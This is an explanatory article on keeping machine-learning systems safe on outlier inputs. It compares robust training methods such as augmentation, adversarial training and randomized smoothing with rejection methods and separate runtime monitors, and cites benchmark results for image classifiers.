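# Keeping AI safe on outlier inputs: robust design and separate monitors

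## What are outlier inputs, and what are the two ways to guard against them?

An outlier input is unlike the inputs that developers built and trained an AI model to handle. Models learn from a finite set of examples, so in use they receive inputs that those examples don't resemble, such as weather nobody photographed, objects nobody labelled, or images that someone altered to cause a mistake. The model usually returns an answer anyway, often with high confidence, and in a car or an aircraft other machinery may act on that answer at once. To guard against this, developers can either design the model to stay safe on outlier inputs or run a separate monitor that rejects them. Which approach fits depends partly on the input, because some outlier inputs have no right answer for even a better model to find.

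### A traffic-sign detector and three signs

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the problem with a traffic-sign detector for a self-driving car on the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the detector was designed for. A rare European sign lies within them, but the model may never learn it because it appears in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn an ordinary sign because of the training settings rather than the data. The developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model happened not to learn that sign. The detector may misread all three signs, though only the Chinese one lies outside the conditions it was designed for.

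A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions that engineers design it for. The term comes from automotive safety. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted it to machine-learning components. The agency's definition mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits. The paper's own ODD, for a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing, requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out along its approach track, on a descent path of between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, in clear daylight, with the whole runway in view.

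The training distribution, which is distinct from the ODD, is the pattern of inputs and labels that produced the training data. An input that does not come from that pattern is out-of-distribution (OOD). Safety authorities recommend that developers collect data to represent the ODD, but the data can match it only loosely. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic landing images against the positional limits of their ODD, only about 64 per cent fell inside, and they discarded the rest before training.

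Neither the ODD nor the training distribution settles whether the model gets a given input right. For that, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model. Write X for the inputs the task covers, f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) for the right answer. The model scope is then

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)},

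the set of inputs on which this particular model is correct. If developers retrain the model, the scope changes, while the ODD may stay exactly as it was. Nobody can draw the scope in full, since that would take the right answer to every possible input, but developers can estimate it on labelled test data. (The phrase has a rival use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when it fails to activate the internal features on which the model relies, whether or not the answer comes out right.)

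The three sets overlap but are not identical. A model often generalises, meaning that it answers correctly on some inputs from outside the training distribution, but it also errs on some inputs from inside it. The ordinary sign that the model failed to learn is one such error. It is within the ODD and well represented in the data but outside the model scope, so a check that looked only for unusual images would not flag it. The rare sign is at the edge of the training distribution, where examples are few, and the Chinese sign is outside all three sets. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution entirely inside the ODD, as the authorities recommend, but they note that in theory neither set contains the other.

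The edge of the training distribution is also blurred. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened a set of small test photographs that a standard image classifier had labelled with 93.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent at twice the original brightness factor, 55.2 per cent at three times and 37.9 per cent at four. It is unclear whether the pictures at twice the original factor are out-of-distribution, because they look different from the training data but the model still gets four in five of them right. Researchers usually settle this by convention, counting the test images that came with the training set as in-distribution and some other collection as out-of-distribution. The ODD has a firmer edge where the people who define it can state it as a range of measured values, and the model scope has an exact but invisible edge.

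### Covariate shift, semantic shift and adversarial examples

Inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or content. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their right answers. Formally, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Fog is the standard example, and another is night driving with a model trained on daytime images. Hodge and colleagues add less obvious causes, including a camera mounting that has worn loose, a software module that uses Celsius in a system that expects Fahrenheit, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

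Semantic shift is a change in what inputs contain, typically a class of object that was absent from training. Authors formalise it in different ways. Hodge and colleagues, for example, split it into label shift, where a new class appears, and concept shift, where the definition of an existing class changes. For safety, it matters whether any of the model's possible answers fits the new content. A change in how often known classes occur does not raise the same difficulty. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is uncommon. In winter a larger share of patients are sick, but each X-ray still has a correct reading, and the hospital can fairly expect the model to give it.

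An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. The alteration may be a faint pattern across the pixels or a printed patch on a physical object. Researchers disagree on whether these inputs are out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues list them among the kinds of out-of-distribution data that the literature studies, while Dario and colleagues use them as an example of errors inside the training distribution, since they look unchanged to a human. Either way, the alteration doesn't change what the input means, so a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it is still a stop sign.

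### Two meanings of robustness

Software engineers faced unexpected inputs long before machine learning, and they call the ability to handle them robustness. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the field's international vocabulary standard, defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component can "function correctly in the presence of invalid ...".

Whether an input is valid depends on the specification the program's designers wrote. *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) gives the example of a hospital database of body temperatures. An entry of 34 degrees is invalid if the specification allows values from 35 to 38, but valid if it allows 33 to 40. If a nurse measures 38 and types 36, the entry is wrong but valid under either specification, so the program cannot detect the mistake. According to Ladkin, a program functions correctly on an invalid input if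 it recognises the input as invalid and acts accordingly, for instance by raising an error. It isn't expected to work out the correct temperature.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "robustness" in a different sense. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes it as a trained model's capacity to keep making reliable predictions under specified changes in its inputs, so the model has to keep giving good answers. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) deliberately combines the two senses. In this combined sense, which is the useful one for safety, robustness is the ability to keep working correctly or safely on unusual, invalid or hostile inputs, which sometimes requires a right answer and sometimes a refusal.

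The older practice does not carry over easily to models, though. A program can check in one line whether a temperature is within a range. But a photograph of a Chinese sign has the same format as one of a European sign, and no simple rule about pixel values separates them. For a model, an invalid input is an outlier input for which the task defines no right answer, or one outside the conditions the developers designed the system for. Recognising it may take a second machine learning model.

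### Inputs with and without a right answer

A familiar sign in fog still has a right answer because the fog changes only how the sign looks. Developers can therefore require the model to find that answer and treat a failure as a defect to fix. The same is true of a rare sign, or an ordinary sign that the model failed to learn, and more data or better training might fix those failures.

If the Chinese sign instead means something for which the European detector has no output, any label the detector picks will be wrong. In the notation of Guérin and colleagues, Ω(x) is not among the classes that f can return, so training on the existing classes cannot bring the sign into the model scope. The only safe response is to reject the input. Mohseni and colleagues likewise conclude that a handwriting model should abstain when given a character from an alphabet it was not trained on.

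Researchers disagree about which side of this line the foggy sign belongs on in practice. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should cope with them, and reserves detection for semantic shift. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the opposite view of photographs of skin lesions that also show ink marks or colour charts. The marks and charts don't change the diagnosis, but they degrade the model's performance, so they argue that the detector should flag these images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats generalising to shifted inputs and detecting them as different goals, and holds that developers must choose between them deliberately, because a model that reads a sign easily through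 mild fog gives little signal that the fog was there.

*TrustLoRA* (2025) avoids the disagreement by using failure detection as its criterion. Under this criterion, a system should accept an answer only when the input belongs to a known class and the model has classified it correctly, and abstain otherwise. It should therefore abstain on both a foggy sign that the model misreads and a sign of an unknown class. This seems the better criterion for safety, since a wrong answer does harm whatever kind of shift caused it. It is also harder to meet. *TrustLoRA* reports that covariate shift makes known and unknown classes difficult to tell apart.

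The distinction between the two kinds of input is not always clear. In their experiment, Guérin and colleagues brightened test pictures, including one of a dog, and they ask whether the bleached version should still be labeled a dog. Similarly, fog can thicken gradually until nobody could read the sign.

Developers can settle part of this in advance, when they write the ODD. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that failures on perturbed or abnormal inputs stem from an inadequate ODD, just as certifiers of conventional airborne software treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. On this view, the ODD should include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. For example, the model would have to handle fog up to a stated density, and images with thicker fog would be rejected, even though the model might have guessed the sign's meaning correctly.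 The argument is sound as far as developers can list the abnormal cases. But Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating domain, so there will always be some outlier inputs that developers did not foresee when they wrote the ODD.

### Robust design and separate monitors

Surveys of AI safety methods regularly list robustness and detection as separate approaches. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) lists detecting and rejecting outlier inputs as one family of methods and improving robustness to unseen inputs as another. Mohseni and colleagues similarly distinguish improving a model's robustness from detecting its errors at run time.

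In robust design, developers choose the model's data, architecture and training so that the model itself behaves safely on outlier inputs. For the foggy sign, this means enlarging the model scope to include it. For the Chinese sign, it means built-in rejection, where the model is trained to give no answer to such inputs. It is hard to know when this work is done. Könighofer and colleagues note that no automated method can check whether a system generalises well enough never to produce an unsafe output.

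A separate monitor leaves the model unchanged and checks at run time whether the rest of the system may use its output. When the monitor rejects an output, the system turns to a fallback, such as handing control to a human driver. The model still misreads the foggy sign, but the monitor can stop the misreading from affecting the brakes. A monitor can also reject a correct output or accept a wrong one, and Könighofer and colleagues caution that outlier detection often needs extra data or domain knowledge that some applications lack. They find no strict guarantee of safety in either robust design or monitoring. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that raise an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs, as a complement to making the model robust beforehand.

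Rejection is therefore part of both routes. Hodge and colleagues call a detector inside the model a filter and one that surrounds the model a wrapper. A filter is efficient because a single algorithm handles both the model's task and rejection, but how well it rejects inputs depends closely on the model. A wrapper provides an independent second judgement, and its designers can target errors on ordinary-looking inputs, such as the unlearned sign. However, it requires a second algorithm, which often works with only one model.

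Many methods fall between these descriptions, because a monitor can be more or less separate from the model. Anthony and colleagues compared forty ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Five change the model's architecture or training, for example by adding a "reject" class to its possible answers, and five are wholly external to it. The other thirty use the outputs or inner layers of a finished model without changing it. Anthony and colleagues count these as internal because they depend on values the model computes. Guérin and colleagues would call them monitors, because engineers attach them afterwards and the model itself hasn't learned to reject inputs.

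## How can a model be trained to handle unusual inputs correctly?

When an outlier input has a right answer, such as a familiar sign in fog, developers can try to train the model to handle it. The simplest way is to train on more varied data. In adversarial training, developers search for the alterations that mislead the model most, then train on those. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of each input and uses the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes. These methods have made image classifiers much harder to fool, but they protect mainly against the kinds of change developers prepared for, and they usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

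### More varied training data

In data augmentation, developers add altered copies of their training images and keep the original labels. For example, they might add blur, noise or artificial fog to a photograph of a stop sign. This suits covariate shift, because the correct label stays the same. Training penalises the model when the alteration changes its answer, which favours features of the sign that survive blur and fog. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters images more drastically with MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another.

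Researchers measure the benefit on variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created an early variant, ImageNet-C, in 2018 by adding noise, blur, fog and similar effects to the ordinary test photographs at increasing levels of severity. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) lists variants that depart further from the originals, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

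Even a model trained for robustness can do well on ImageNet and badly on its variants. *EasyRobust* (2025) describes a software toolkit for such training and reports results for a small model that uses robustness methods other than adversarial training. The model scores 82.10 per cent on the ordinary ImageNet test but only 23.24 per cent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places.

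Training on a wider range of real images appears to help more. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions, classifies a photograph by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version scores 75.5 per cent on ImageNet and 68.9 per cent on ObjectNet, a drop of about 7 points, compared with 59 for the toolkit's model. The comparison is rough because CLIP is a much larger model and its training images probably included many objects in odd places. But including such images is also how broader data helps, since it leaves fewer inputs that are unlike the training set.

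The benefit depends on which images the developers collect. OpenCLIP has the same design as OpenAI's model but was trained on a different set of 400 million images. It scores within three points of OpenAI's model on ImageNet, but only 46.5 per cent on ImageNet-A, where OpenAI's model scores 70.8. Later training can also undo the benefit. When researchers trained CLIP further on ImageNet alone, using a method called TeCoA, its ImageNet score rose to 80.1 per cent but its ObjectNet score fell to 47.6. TeCoA also trains on adversarial examples, so the narrower data may not be the only cause.

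### Adversarial training

In augmentation, developers choose alterations at random or from a list, so they can easily miss the one that fools the model. In adversarial training, they search for that alteration. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2018.

Training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, developers hold the model fixed, take a training image and search for the altered version that gives the highest loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. In the outer step, they adjust the model's internal weights to lower the loss on that altered version. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the whole procedure as

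min_θ Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ S(xᵢ)} L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ), where S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε}.

θ is the model's weights, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its right label and L is the loss. The budget ε is the largest change the search may make, and p determines how that change is measured. Most image research uses p = ∞, which limits each colour value separately. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the search change each one by up to 8 levels, which people hardly notice.

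Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They calculate whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss, then move every value a small step in the direction that raises it. If the result falls outside the budget, they move it back to the nearest point inside. They then repeat the process. Huang and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and they can use the remaining six to search along the edge for an input with a higher loss.

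The inner search makes training slow. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. In their 2024 work, they reduced the computation by using smaller images and a one-step search for most of the training, then finishing with a short phase of full-size images and a three-step search. In a trial on a medium-sized model, the smaller images cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under attack by about 2 points.

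A weak search can also leave the model with no protection against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on networks trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. The network trained on the simplest such attack classified 74.61 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero under a stronger attack. It had learned to withstand the particular attack used in training, and its accuracy on unaltered images did not reveal the problem.

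### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search may find an alteration that training missed. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 how randomized smoothing can provide one. The system makes many copies of an input x and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. It then classifies all the copies with an ordinary model and returns the most common answer. Let pA be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and pB an upper bound on the runner-up's share. No alteration of x can then change the answer if its length, in the ordinary Euclidean sense, is less than

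R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, the winner gets 90 per cent of the vote and the runner-up gets 10 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who shifts the input by a distance r also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, which brings both shares to one half, so the winner stays ahead under any smaller shift.

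A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. It measures the total change across the image, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if an attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers a change of less than half a level out of 255 in each value. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, it covers about 3 levels. Developers can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but noise hides detail, so the winning label's share of the vote tends to fall.

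The vote also takes a lot of computation, since the model must run many times on every input. Huang and colleagues note that methods with provable guarantees often add substantial computation at run time, or do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained models. The shares pA and pB are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It covers only whether the answer will stay the same, not whether the answer is right.

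### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports two figures for each. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without adversarial training fall below 10 per cent robust accuracy on this test. RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness at run time, such as randomized smoothing, so its leading models rely on adversarial training.

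The leaderboard has changed little lately. Its most recent model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The top entry on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, is a large network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The table also includes a later model from outside the leaderboard, ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues (2025) trained adversarially on about a billion web images.

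| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary model | 94.78 | 0.0 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top entry, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top entry, 2023 | 75.22 | 42.66 | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80 | 62.12 | Bunzel |
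| ImageNet, 4/255 | ΔCLIP, 2025 | 74.8 | 60.0 | Wang and colleagues |

The ordinary model gets almost 95 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images right but none under attack, so the gain from adversarial training is large. Attackers can still defeat the best model on more than a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, they can defeat the best model on more than half.

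The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255, comes from a model that is not in the table. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained this billion-parameter network on about a billion images. Its accuracy is nearly 9 points above that of the best of the thirty ImageNet models that Bunzel catalogued.

All these scores are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. MeanSparse at first appeared to lead the CIFAR-10 table with 75.28 per cent, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10. However, *Beyond Accuracy* reports the criticism that AutoAttack changes images so much that the changes are easy to detect. If so, a system with a monitor might be safer against this attack than the model's robust accuracy suggests.

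### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary counterparts. On average, the robust models scored 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the test, and none gained more than 0.4 points. About half of the models had no counterpart with exactly the same architecture, so Bunzel used a similar one. With exact matches only, the average drop was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

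Clean accuracy falls further as the perturbation budget grows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one fast training method on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 89.02 per cent at a budget of 2/255, 79.81 at 8/255 and 58.43 at 16/255. This is probably because the model has to give the same answer throughout a larger region around each image, so it cannot use faint details that would help it on ordinary images. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this kind of trade-off is inherent.

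Other results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes two ImageNet models with the same clean accuracy, 75.3 per cent, but different accuracy under AutoAttack, 38.8 and 47.0 per cent. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that raises clean and robust accuracy together. However, its baselines are earlier forms of adversarial training, so the result shows that those forms lost more accuracy than necessary, and leaves open whether a model can be made robust without losing any clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss of clean accuracy for its own method and calls this a common trade-off.

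Developers can also combine two networks. MixedNUTS, an entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its accuracy is 83.08 per cent on ordinary images and 41.80 per cent under attack. That is almost 8 points higher than the top single network on ordinary images and less than 1 point lower under attack.

Whether robustness to attack is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 model of Madry and colleagues was 7.6 points less accurate than the ordinary model on clean images and 44 points more accurate under attack. If every error does equal harm, that model is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 15 per cent of inputs. For the top 2024 model, the same calculation gives about 1.5 per cent. This somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because it is much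 larger than the ordinary model and had far more training images. Compared with the best ordinary models on CIFAR-10, which reach 99.5 per cent accuracy, its threshold would be about 7 per cent.

### Changes the training did not cover

A high score against one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to others. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of robustness auditing in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, and hold that a claim of robustness must therefore name the condition it covers, such as a minimum accuracy under a stated level of noise. A model that withstands attacks at 8/255 may still fail in fog, which can change the colours of an image by far more than 8 levels. Mohseni and colleagues point out that engineering guidelines count natural disturbances as safety hazards and deliberate attacks as security hazards. The leaderboard figures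 above cover only deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how well a model handles safety hazards.

Supporters of large-scale training reply that size and variety have narrowed this gap, and good evidence supports part of the claim. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter model only against attacks that limit the change to each colour value separately. They then tested it against attacks that limit the total change, which can concentrate that change on fewer pixels. On two measures of total change, the model beat the best earlier models with the same kind of training by about 14 and 13 points. Protection against one type of attack carried over at least partly to others.

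Wang and colleagues gave ΔCLIP a harder test by attacking it on images that were already unusual. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 81.5 per cent on the renditions of ImageNet-R, 42.9 per cent on ObjectNet and 21.6 per cent on ImageNet-A. A CLIP model whose adversarial training used only ImageNet scored 41.9, 13.1 and 3.0 per cent. So training on varied data from the start made a large difference, but ΔCLIP still misclassified most of the attacked ObjectNet and ImageNet-A images.

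The same figures cast some doubt on the paper's claim that this robustness came with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. ΔCLIP scores close to OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet and better on ImageNet-R. But on unaltered ImageNet-A images it scores 46.1 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the OpenAI version that takes images of the same size. ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on more images, so it would be fairer to compare it with an ordinary model of the same size and training data.

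More computing power may not close the rest of the gap. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 to 71 per cent in six years, and that the best models are often very large ones from industrial laboratories. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robustness to model size and data, which predict a plateau near 90 per cent however much computation developers use. In a small test they ran, people's accuracy on attacked images also levelled off near 90 per cent, because some of the attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Those images no longer have a right answer, so the shortfall on them is not a defect in the model.

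The methods in this section all need the right answer to be one the model can give. Augmentation copies the label from the original image, adversarial training lowers the loss measured against that label, and smoothing can only return one of the model's existing classes. If a European detector receives a Chinese sign that matches none of its classes, most of the noisy copies may still agree on one European sign, and smoothing would then guarantee a stable wrong answer. Developers can add a caption for a new sign to a model like CLIP without retraining it, but the model still picks the best caption on its list even when none fits.

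## How can a model be built to reject inputs it cannot handle?

Developers can build a model to withhold answers that are probably wrong. The classic method, Chow's rule, rejects an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. It works well on ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind but fails on inputs unlike the training data, because standard networks often give those high confidence. To correct this, developers can train the model on examples of outliers, or change the network so that its confidence provably drops on inputs far from the training data. Both methods work better on outliers that look very different from the training data than on those that resemble it, such as a foreign traffic sign.

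### Chow's rule

A system can be designed to reject an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives this modern form of the rule, which comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and in 1970 he published a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections.

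Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, C_e the cost of an error and C_r the cost of a rejection, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_e, while rejecting always costs C_r. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − p)C_e < C_r, which means p > 1 − C_r/C_e.

If an error carries a loss of 20 and a rejection a loss of 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/20, or 95 per cent. The expected loss from answering is 2 at 90 per cent confidence, twice the loss from rejecting, and 0.4 at 98 per cent.

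When developers cannot assign a numerical penalty to a rejection, they can instead limit the error rate among accepted inputs or set a minimum share of inputs that the model must answer. The 2021 paper shows that the best strategy in both cases is still to take the model's best answer and reject it where its expected loss is too high.

All this assumes that p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the model's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Chow's 1957 paper assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. Nobody has that information for an outlier input, so the error in p can be very large.

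### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when the input falls where the model has not captured the true relation between inputs and answers. For example, two signs may look identical when blurred, or the model may be too simple to represent the boundary between two classes. More training data does not solve either problem. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be reliable.

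The ordinary sign that Hodge and colleagues describe, which the detector failed to learn, calls for ambiguity rejection. The Chinese sign calls for novelty rejection, and the rare European sign falls somewhere between the two.

Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the model's highest class probability is below a threshold, works for ambiguous inputs. If the training data contain similar pictures with different labels, training pushes the model to divide its probability between those labels, and the highest probability falls below the threshold. Training has no such effect on novel inputs. A standard classifier has to divide 100 per cent among the classes it was built with, and it was not trained to spread that total evenly when none of them fits.

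### Why networks are overconfident far from the training data

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_r e^(z_r). The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it depends on the gaps between the logits. If there are two classes, with logits 2a and a, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which is 73 per cent at a = 1, just over 95 per cent at a = 3 and above 99.99 per cent at a = 10. Making both logits larger while keeping their ratio the same is therefore enough to pass the confidence threshold.

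Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network makes high-confidence predictions on inputs far from its training data. The network is built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α, so the confidence in one class approaches 100 per cent.

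The proof covers networks with ReLU units or a close variant and the usual kinds of layer, but not networks with smooth units. It requires that no two classes have the same linear coefficients within a region, because the gap between their outputs would then stay constant there. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for every direction x except a set with zero volume. The proof also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which is not true of pixel values in an image.

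That last condition protects images less than it might seem to. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then moved the colour values back into the valid range, and on each of four datasets at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images still received more than 95 per cent confidence. The CIFAR-10 network also gave unaltered photographs of house numbers an average confidence of 80 per cent, although none of its ten classes is a number. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of its ordinary test pictures also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

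Raising the threshold cannot solve the problem in general, because the confidence can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, cannot solve it either. In the two-class example, dividing by 10 only means that a has to reach 100 instead of 10 to give the same confidence.

### A trained reject output

Chow's rule uses a model trained to answer every input. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained a network to learn classification and rejection together. They compare this to preparing for an exam in which students answer only five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

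SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head f gives the class, and the selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, with the network rejecting the input if g is too low. Developers choose a target coverage c, the share of inputs that the network should answer. For training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss ℓ, training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ max(0, c − coverage)².

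The first term is the average loss on accepted inputs, so the network can lower it by rejecting inputs it tends to get wrong. The second term penalises the network for rejecting too many. The third head learns to classify every training example, and developers discard it after training. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction of the examples, possibly the wrong ones, before it had learned useful features.

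On CIFAR-10 the network misclassified 6.79 per cent of images when it answered all of them. At 90 per cent coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate on accepted images was 2.43 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for a plain confidence threshold on an ordinary network. At 75 per cent coverage the rates were 0.48 and 0.63 per cent. With the penalties used above, 20 for an error and 1 for a rejection, answering every image gives a total penalty of about 136 per hundred images. At 75 per cent coverage a plain threshold reduces this to about 34, and SelectiveNet to about 32. A plain threshold therefore provides nearly all of the benefit, and training the network to reject images adds little.

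Later methods replaced the selection head with an extra class. One of them, Deep Gamblers, turns a task with C classes into one with C + 1 and uses the probability of the last class to decide when to abstain (*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, 2026). Self-adaptive training also adds a class, and uses a running average of the model's own predictions during training. It adds the option to abstain only after a delay, so that the model learns the original classes first (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), which introduced the method, its error rate on CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent coverage was 1.93 per cent, compared with 2.19 for Deep Gamblers. Self-adaptive training also had a lower error rate than SelectiveNet with no rejection, at 6.05 per cent, so part of its lead over SelectiveNet comes from better classification.

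However, a trained reject output does not reliably outperform a plain threshold. On one dataset in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), SelectiveNet had an error rate of 7.1 per cent at a target coverage of 90 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the plain threshold. The difference is close to the measurement uncertainty, but the result does not support the claim that a trained reject output is better.

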